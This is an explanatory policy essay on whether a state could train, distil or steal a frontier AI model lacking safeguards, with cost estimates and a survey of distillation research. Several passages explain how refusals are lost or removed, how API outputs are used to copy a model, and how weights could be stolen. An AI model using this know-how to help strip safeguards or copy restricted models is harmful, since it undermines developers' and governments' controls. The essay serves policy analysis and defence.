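# Could a government build an equivalent frontier AI model without safeguards, and what would that mean for export controls and access rules?

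## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current frontier models write software, answer research-level science questions and work on a computer for hours without help. Companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Their useful skills are hard to separate from the dangerous ones, because a model that finds flaws in a program so that its owner can repair them can find the same flaws for an intruder. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use, from training a model to refuse certain requests to checking who the customer is. Governments also set limits. The United States restricts exports of the chips that companies use to train models, and in June 2026 it restricted access to two models from the US company Anthropic. Lawyers writing in the National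 Law Review described the June restriction as the first known use of export controls for that purpose.

A government restricted by export controls or access rules can train its own model, train a copy on the answers of the model it can't access, or steal that model. In each case, it becomes the operator and decides what the model refuses.

### Four questions in one

Arguments about this usually answer four questions at once:

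1. Capability: can a state get a model equal to the restricted one, and when?
2. Route: does it get there by training, by copying or by theft?
3. Safeguards: would the resulting model refuse dangerous requests?
4. Policy: do the answers change what export controls and access rules should do?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) covers all four within a few paragraphs. It accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying abilities from Anthropic's Claude models, predicts that the copies are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", warns that they could end up in military and intelligence systems, and concludes that the case for chip controls has grown stronger. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right; for example, a copy might be capable and still have good safeguards, or have none and be too weak to matter. Anthropic argues that copying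 undermines chip controls but also strengthens the reasons for them, because copying at scale also takes advanced chips. Whether that argument holds depends on how many chips a copy needs, which depends on the route used to make it. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since it sells the models in question and has consistently supported export controls.

### How developers build a model, and where safeguards enter

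A model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Whoever holds them can run the model and train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages, and developers can add safeguards at each one.

In pretraining, a developer runs software that adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting a very large collection of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains broad knowledge but does not consistently refuse any type of request.

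Later training shapes how the base model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the software rewards the better ones. The reward can come from human ratings, or from an automatic check where answers are either right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Developers also use this stage to teach models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers reward it for refusing, then attack it with disguised versions of those requests and train it to refuse those too.

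The developer then builds the trained model into a product with other software around it. Most users reach the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests while it stays on the provider's servers.

| Stage | Safeguard the developer can add | Does it travel with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Leaving hazardous material out of the data | Yes, as missing knowledge |
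| Later training | Safety training | Yes, until someone trains it away |
| Building the product | Filters on requests and answers; standing safety instructions | No |
| Running the service | Checks on customers; monitoring of accounts | No |

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data is the deepest of these protections, but it works better against some dangers than others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update* that data filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. They also point out that coding skill is both commercially valuable and useful for attacks. Developers are unlikely to filter programming out of their data, so protection against cyberattacks depends mainly on the other measures in the table.

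One model can also be released as two products that differ in the last column. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When they flag a request involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 users with cyber clearance get the full model on cyber questions.

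Mythos 5 still has safeguards. Anthropic chooses the customers, and some refusals are built into the weights. In Anthropic's tests, the later Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The company also used a "helpful-only" version in those tests, a variant that complies where the product would refuse. So a less guarded equivalent of a frontier model exists inside the company from the start. The company's security and its choice of partners keep that version from a foreign government.

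### Distillation, with one riddle

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms or access restrictions (US agencies call this adversarial or malicious distillation). The distiller can do this through an account with API access and does not need the teacher's weights.

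A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can illustrate distillation. What is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model worked through the riddle line by line, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, and answered "a coffee bean". To distil the reasoning model, an engineer sends it the riddle, saves the riddle with the full worked answer, and trains the first model to reproduce that answer.

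The training itself is simple. At each point in the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the engineer's software computes

loss = − Σ log p(teacher's next word | riddle, answer so far),

where the sum runs over all the words of the answer. It then shifts the student's weights so as to lower the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student gives "coffee" a probability of 0.05 at the place where the teacher wrote it. That word adds about 3.0 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.6, it adds about 0.5.

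A student model trained on the teacher's answer to one riddle learns only that riddle. Answers to many thousands of varied prompts share a way of working (split the problem, list candidates, check each one), which the distiller wants the student to learn. This is also why many providers hide or summarise the chain of thought. Distillers can also use the teacher as a grader. Anthropic reported prompts that made Claude grade answers so that its grades could serve as the reward in another model's reinforcement learning.

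Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. It can narrow a developer's gap with the leader. A product like Fable 5 makes even that harder, because when its classifiers work, a distiller who asks about hacking or virology gets the weaker model's answers.

### Three ways to end up without safeguards

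Nothing in the coffee-bean transcript concerns refusal. A student trained on riddles, mathematics and code sees no examples of a teacher declining a request, and the teacher's filters are separate programs that distillation does not copy. The first way to lose safeguards is therefore that the student does not inherit them. *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning without the constraints that had kept the teacher's output safe. This loss is avoidable, as *SafeSteer* (2026) showed by deliberately distilling refusals into students without passing on the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests. Many students have also had safety training before distillation begins, and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) showed that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken those refusals.

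A developer may also never add safeguards. China requires companies to test their models, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the overwhelming majority of the testing effort goes into political and social content. A model could pass such tests with little protection against use in cyberattacks. A government that builds a model for its own hackers has no reason to make it refuse hacking requests. It might well release a version with safeguards to the public, much as Anthropic sells Fable 5 and lends out Mythos 5.

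The remaining possibility is to remove the safeguards from an existing model, which requires its weights. A government could steal these or download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that users who have the weights can trivially disable filters outside the model. Removing refusals built into the weights takes some further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that malicious users can do this, but adds that running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. A state with a large budget is one of those actors, so this limit gives no reassurance about it. Some of the paper's writers work at Z.AI, a Chinese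 company that publishes open-weight models, so the acknowledgement goes against the company's commercial interest, while the point about resources favors it.

Officials and companies often blur these mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Anthropic claimed that copies fail to retain safeguards. A distilled student never contained the teacher's filters, so there is nothing to strip, and Kratsios's wording better fits stolen or downloaded weights. Failure to inherit safeguards is hardly a separate problem for a laboratory that runs its own later training, because it can add whatever the student did not pick up.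 If the finished model lacks safeguards, the developer chose that or did not try hard enough.

### Equivalent to what, and when

An equivalent model here is one that matches the original on the tasks that matter for the use in question. Similar scores on benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, do not establish that. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, Kratsios's memorandum says only that distilled models perform comparably to the originals on select benchmarks at lower cost, and that they do not fully replicate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model is in practice. Benchmark scores alone are therefore not enough to show that a government has an equivalent model today.

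Equivalence some months later is much easier to believe. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by less than a year, which is a different comparison, although many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The ChinaTalk interviewers cite two forecasts of when a Chinese model will match Mythos. A co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), who has a commercial interest in the claim, promised a match before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027. Anthropic gave its first partners a Mythos model in April 2026, so the forecasts imply a delay of roughly eight to ten months.

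How much such a delay helps depends on the concern. In a race for the lead, a rival that matches the April model the following February is still behind, because the leader has a better model by then. The comparison with the leader matters less for a specific danger. A model that can break into hospital networks can do so whether or not a better one exists, and the delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix the flaws the model would exploit.

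A state may also need equivalence on a single dangerous task. In June 2026, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) described a Chinese model said to rival Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities. If that is true, the two models are equal at one part of an attack. Anthropic says Mythos-class models also carry out reconnaissance, write the exploit and move through the victim's network. But a specialised model could be far behind on general tests and still be good enough for the one job its owner has in mind, so a seven-month average lag is a poor guide to any single danger.

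No agreed threshold connects any of this to policy. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington who wanted a larger American lead how large it had to be, and got no clear answer. She also argues that observers of China tend to mistake resources for capabilities.

### Which state

Most of the evidence concerns companies. MeriTalk reported that when three US agencies issued a warning about distillation in September 2026, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI as the culprits. A company isn't part of a government just because they share a country, so "state actor" here means government bodies, and includes companies or laboratories only where they work at a government's direction. The separation can be thin in practice, since armed forces can buy commercial models or download published ones. What outsiders can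 know is also limited, because public benchmarks would miss a model kept inside laboratories and ministries. A second ChinaTalk article, also titled *China's Mythos Moment*, includes a scenario in which a Chinese equivalent is kept this way and the rest of the world hears only rumours.

China is also unrepresentative of governments in general. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, estimated that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent. That leaves about 12 percent for all other countries combined, including US allies. A government with a small share of that remainder cannot train a frontier model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Its realistic options are to distil or steal an existing model, or to download one published by a richer country's laboratories and remove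 its refusals. Even then, it needs enough chips to run the model. What such a government can build therefore depends largely on what others choose to release.

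## What it costs to train, copy or steal a frontier model

Training a frontier model from scratch takes more computing power than most countries have. Training an already capable model to copy a frontier model's answers takes far less, but the copier must first have that capable model. Stealing a frontier model takes hardly any computing power until the thief runs it, but it requires people who can get past the defences of a laboratory that expects attempts at theft.

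### Training from scratch

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Newer frontier models have probably taken more, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

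How long such a run lasts depends on the number of chips, their speed, and how much of that speed the developer gets out of them. Suppose the developer has 200,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. xAI's Colossus 1 was the first data centre to reach that capacity, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's records. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. It spends part of its time waiting for data from other chips, so suppose the developer gets 40 percent of the maximum. Then

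time = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days.

That is about 351 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an hour on one chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00, which puts the run at $530 million to $1.05 billion. They assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent, rather than 40 percent, for pretraining on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 25 percent, the same run takes 117 days and costs $840 million to $1.7 billion. A run five times larger, as the growth trend implies for mid-2026, would take all 200,000 chips a year even at 40 percent utilisation.

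The final run is also the smaller part of the cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6 percent of it went on final runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. If a government starting from nothing spent in the same proportions, the whole programme behind the 73-day run would cost $5.5 billion to $11 billion, excluding salaries.

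A latecomer should need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already shown what works. Final training runs should then take up a larger share of its research computing. Denain and Wu checked this at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax, which fits the prediction, but only 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12 percent if its video models are left out of the final runs. With data from three companies and wide error margins, nobody can yet say how much a follower saves on experiments.

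### Which governments could pay

Many governments could afford a billion dollars for a training run, and quite a few could afford ten billion for the programme around it. Getting the chips is harder. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on new computing capacity, because manufacturers need years to add factories. A government with the money could still have to wait behind American cloud companies for chips.

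Most existing AI chips are in the United States, as the Federal Reserve's figures showed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly reports that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. In an older count of clusters, from May 2025, Epoch AI described Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

Analysts compare chips of different types by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that some 60 of the largest data centres together have about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's total. This implies a world total of about 44 million, so the 200,000 in the example would be a little under half a percent.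 A country needs roughly that share, in one place and free for the whole run, to repeat the Grok 4 run in 73 days.

**China** has access to far more than that, by one estimate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter chip controls, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian technology site ServerNews. The total includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and it is spread over many owners and sites. Liang counts only three Chinese data centres among the world's 60 largest.

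Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives a better idea of what Beijing could do without foreign chips. It cost $6.4 billion, and its Huawei chips provide as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The Grok 4 run would occupy the whole site for about six months, assuming, generously, that Huawei's chips also reach 40 percent utilisation. A run five times larger would take two and a half years. At Horinger's price per unit of computing power, a cluster as large as the one in the example would cost about $16 billion to build.

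Chinese laboratories have therefore relied on foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented capacity abroad makes up a fifth of China's supply but a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A US rule of November 2026 is meant to end this remote access. Smuggling adds more chips, but nobody can measure well how many. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It counts only chips that physically entered China. The median would be about a third of China's total, whereas the Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* put smuggled chips at a fifth and rented ones at nearly a quarter.

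Finding skilled people is a smaller obstacle for China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and a growing number stay. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, but a government that wanted a model badly enough could make up the difference. So China could pay for a training run on the scale of Grok 4 and carry it out at home, though slowly. A run at the scale of late 2026 would require pooling several of its best sites or using foreign chips.

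**The Gulf states** have the money but need US permission to buy American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Each company's full purchase would match the peak speed of nearly 90,000 H100s, or about one Horinger. A Gulf government that used the chips for a model Washington objected to would risk losing its next delivery.

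**European governments** can buy chips more freely, but they have little computing power now. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe to have only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2031. A joint European programme could afford a frontier training run, but most countries acting alone would struggle to find enough capacity in one place.

**Russia** could also spend a billion dollars, but the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips since 2022, so Russia would have to use smuggled or rented chips. How many it has obtained this way is not well documented. Most other governments could neither buy the chips nor staff the programme.

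### Copying through the API

A distiller has to pay for the teacher's answers and for training the student on them. Suppose the student has 50 billion active parameters, the weights used to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), and the distiller collects 28.8 million exchanges with the teacher. That is the same order of magnitude as the 16 million that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories in February 2026. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, the training data comes to 144 billion tokens.

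Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. That gives

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.44 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.3 × 10²² FLOP,

which is less than one ten-thousandth of the Grok 4 run. A thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation would finish in about 30 hours, and renting them would cost less than $100,000. The answers cost far more. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, they come to $3.6 million.

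By these figures, the copying step needs so few chips that no realistic limit on a large country's supply would stop it. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit copying, and the IAPS memo *AI Distillation Attacks* repeats the argument. If chip controls do limit copying, they do so through factors the calculation leaves out.

The largest omission is the training the student model needs beyond distillation. It needs pretraining on about 20 trillion tokens of ordinary text before it can learn from 144 billion tokens of the teacher's work, and it will probably need reinforcement learning of its own. IAPS notes that distillation may not help much with reinforcement learning, and that a teacher's answers sometimes fail to improve a student at all. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model spends most of its time writing answers. The table is based on the assumption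 that reinforcement learning takes as many operations as pretraining, but at 10 percent chip utilisation instead of 40 percent.

| Step | FLOP | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run on the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 351 million | $530 million to $1.05 billion |
| Student: training on the teacher's answers | 4.3 × 10²² | 30,000 | under $100,000, plus $3.6 million for the answers |
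| Student: pretraining | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 million | $6 million to $13 million |
| Student: reinforcement learning | 6 × 10²⁴ | 17 million | $25 million to $51 million |

With these steps included, training the student takes about one fortieth of the operations of the frontier run. The developer must also pay for experiments and failed runs. If final training is 12 to 23 percent of research computing, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, the developer would spend between $140 million and $515 million in all. The two companies' actual budgets are at the lower end of that range. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year and Z.ai $216 million, although Z.ai's figure excludes hardware it owns. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either.

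A government with less money can download an open-weight model and use that as the student. Someone else has already paid for the pretraining and usually for much of the reinforcement learning, so the remaining cost could fall to a few million dollars. Experiments are needed to measure how much the student gains from the teacher's answers, because the price of the answers doesn't show this. Collecting answers from a new model can begin quickly. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected its collection to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

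### The $5.6 million model

The best-known cost figure in this debate comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. In its December 2024 technical report on the model V3, DeepSeek put training at 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted in the report that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

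The arithmetic holds up. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula used above gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pretraining, or about 1/150 of the Grok 4 run. At Denain and Wu's range of rental prices, V3's pretraining would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. V3 was cheap partly because DeepSeek's engineers were good at saving computing power, and partly because its run was much smaller than the largest American ones.

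In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and people began citing V3's $5.6 million training cost as R1's. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours. Just Security still gives R1's reported training cost as about $6 million and calls it a fraction of the investments made by leading American laboratories. Those investments include experiments, failed runs and chips, which DeepSeek left out of its figure. It would be fairer to compare the $5.6 million with the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on its final runs in 2024, although that sum covers several models.

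US officials have objected to the methods they say made DeepSeek efficient. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said after R1's release that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 a senior official said the US government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Just Security reports both statements but not the evidence for them, and the US government has an interest in showing that its chip controls matter.

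The smuggled-chips claim concerns a later model, so it is not evidence that V3's figure was wrong. The distillation claim, if true, would mean that OpenAI had paid for part of the result, but it would not change the number of chip-hours. A government that budgeted $5.6 million to repeat V3 would also need DeepSeek's staff, their earlier experiments and, if Sacks is right, a better model to copy from.

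### Stealing the weights

A government that steals the weights gets the exact model, so it doesn't have to pretrain one and its copy is certain to be equivalent. If the theft happens before the model is released, the government may have it before the laboratory's customers do.

Transferring a model's weights is technically simple. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive and would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 could hold the model, and a few more would leave room for it to run. That would be enough for a small hacking unit, though a government that wanted to offer the model to a whole army or civil service would need many times more. Nearly every state could obtain a few dozen chips. For a country without a frontier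 laboratory, theft is therefore the only one of the three routes on which a shortage of chips hardly matters.

The hard part of stealing a model is getting access to its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, lists 38 ways to reach a laboratory's weights, including stolen passwords, bribed employees and tampered hardware. It also defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. The fourth should withstand a standard operation by a state with strong cyber forces, which RAND assumed would involve up to 100 skilled people working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. The fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion.

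RAND described these attackers to help laboratories plan their defenses, and nobody has measured what a successful theft costs. Still, the lower budget is a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run, and the higher one is about the same as the cost of the run alone. RAND judged in 2024 that no laboratory could yet reach the fifth security level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

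Anthropic's own account a year later was consistent with that. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a security standard meant to protect its weights from criminals, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard explicitly did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. One of the new measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, though this would not stop someone from walking out with a drive. If such a limit held traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying the two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days, giving a security team time to notice.

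Both assessments are old for this field. Laboratories have since had good reason to strengthen their defences and to keep the details private, so outsiders can't tell how much harder theft has become. Governments with capable intelligence services are the most likely to succeed, and these are not always the governments that could pay for a frontier training run. Russia, for example, is much better placed to steal a model than to train one.

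A thief gets one version of one model, without the data, code or staff that produced it, and would have to steal again to keep up with the next release. If the stolen version were a helpful-only variant, the thief would not have to remove refusals.

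## Experiments on copying a model's abilities from its outputs

A government can easily work out what a teacher model's answers would cost, but not how much of the teacher's ability a student model would gain from training on them. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2023, mostly with students of fewer than 15 billion parameters.

### How engineers train on a teacher's outputs

In plain imitation, an engineer trains the student to reproduce the teacher's answers. The loss is the same as in the coffee-bean riddle, averaged over a whole dataset. *SODA* (2026) describes plain imitation as the dominant approach when the engineer can see only the teacher's text.

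An interface that returns only text withholds the teacher's token probabilities. At one point in the riddle, the teacher might have given "coffee" a probability of 0.7 and "pencil" 0.2, but the distiller sees only the word "coffee". Someone with the teacher's weights could see the probability of every token and train the student to match them. Many interfaces also withhold the chain of thought.

If a model shows its reasoning, the engineer can include it in the text that the student imitates. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much this helps, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the student. After training on questions and final answers alone, the student solved 3.4 percent of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K test. Adding reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised that to between 52 and 55 percent. On harder competition problems,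 adding reasoning helped much less, raising the score from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full version, but generally more than answers alone.

The engineer can also let the student write its own answers and have the teacher grade them for reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher compare four of its own answers with eight attempts by the student and write a list of 4 to 12 weighted criteria. The teacher then checked each attempt against the list, and the attempt's reward was the share of the total weight it earned. In one problem, the student had to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the expression is always odd. An attempt that factorised the expression correctly but missed this point earned 17 of 22 points, and one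 that guessed 337 earned 5. When the grader gave a single overall mark instead, the two attempts got 0.70 and 0.55, which left the student a much smaller difference to learn from.

If the teacher's reasoning is hidden, the engineer can have the teacher write practice problems with checkable answers and train the student on them by reinforcement learning. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) used this method for theoretical physics. The student develops its own reasoning without access to the teacher's, but what it can learn is limited by the range of physics on which the teacher can write good problems.

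On-policy distillation deals with a weakness of plain imitation. A student that has only seen the teacher's answers has no practice in continuing after a mistake of its own. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer, and at each token the software compares the student's probabilities q with the probabilities p that the teacher would have assigned at the same point. The usual loss is

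KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)],

summed over every possible token v and averaged over the answer. Researchers call this reverse KL. It needs the teacher's probabilities, so a distiller can use it with an open-weight teacher but not with one that returns only text. Having the teacher grade attempts is a way to get some of the same benefit from text.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

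In 2023 several groups reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models did no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and more data of the same kind did not help. One model copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer to a technical question, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

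The same study found that copying a single ability worked better. Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of one factual test, and its score on that test came close to ChatGPT's. They also found that using a larger base model improved the results far more than adding more ChatGPT answers did.

In early 2025, models trained on another model's outputs began to do well on hard reasoning tests. DeepSeek trained open models on about 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 62.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both tests have definite right answers, so a convincing style would not have helped. DeepSeek also trained the same base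 model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports average scores of 71.55 for the model trained on R1's outputs and 58.45 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. Mistral, a French company, found a smaller difference in a similar comparison, 60.71 against 58.91.

Other groups used far less data. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 reasoning examples from an initial 59,000. *RLKD* (2025) cites an experiment in which training on 17,000 reasoning traces brought a 32-billion-parameter model close to the performance of OpenAI's o1-preview in mathematics and coding. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times.

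A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so a student that improves this quickly must already have most of the knowledge it needs. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tested this idea by training a student on reasoning patterns that contained no new subject knowledge. The student answered correctly more often, but the range of problems it could solve at all did not grow. DeepSeek's students probably gained new mathematical knowledge as well, since 800,000 samples can contain much more of it. The 2025 results therefore fit the 2023 ones better than they first seem to, because the 2025 students had stronger base models and training helped them use what those models had already learned.

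A model trained on another model's outputs may still be partly copying its style even when its scores rise. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined models trained this way to answer medical questions. One with 14 billion parameters improved from 78.9 to 86.8 percent on a medical exam, but the share of faulty steps in the models' reasoning rose by 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured it. Exam scores don't measure these errors, which could harm a user who acts on the intermediate steps.

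### What a distiller can get from text alone

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) trained a student model using 200,000 prompts with answers from a teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The researchers trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator classified as the teacher's. With GPT-4o as the grader, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student's score rose from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 with plain imitation and 51.7 for the teacher.

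Ye and colleagues call this student comparable to its teacher, but the scores are weak evidence for that. The student was within two points of GPT-5-Chat before any distillation, so the scoring barely separated the two models. Close scores on such a scale can hide a large gap, as an experiment by Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) shows in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. Their best 3-billion-parameter student scored less than four points below its teacher, Doubao-Seed-2.0, on a similar scale. But when the judge compared each model's answers with reference answers, the teacher won 82.5 percent of the time and the student 49.9 percent. The student had won 11.9 percent before distillation, so it improved a lot but was still well behind.

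When Hong and colleagues used their grading method with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student's score rose from 24 to 65 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, and from 7 to 42 percent on a harder one. They also tested an open-weight teacher, which let them compare methods that use token probabilities with methods that use only text.

| Model or method | Teacher output used | Average on four mathematics contests (%) |
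|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | none | 15.6 |
| Plain imitation | text | 17.3 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | token probabilities | 32.8 |
| Grading against criteria | text | 45.9 |
| Teacher | – | 56.5 |

The teacher's probabilities were a poor guide to quality. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at a problem, the criteria ranked the correct one higher about 90 percent of the time, while the teacher's probabilities did so only 35 percent of the time, worse than chance. The teacher tended to assign higher probabilities to fluent but faulty reasoning than to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style. Withholding token probabilities therefore does not prevent effective copying, at least for a small student learning mathematics. The comparison is less informative about plain imitation, because the training set had only about 17,000 problems.

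### How far the student's base model limits the copy

The same teacher model can help one student model and do little for another. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, derived for students that are binary classifiers. A low-capacity student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that its own structure can represent, and more data from the teacher cannot help it learn the rest.

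*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models often learned less from long chains of thought or from large teachers than from simpler material. Small models specialised in mathematics had less trouble, which suggests that missing subject knowledge was part of the problem. Reinforcement learning also requires some existing ability. As *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) explains, a model must already produce some correct answers, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Distillation can give a model this initial ability.

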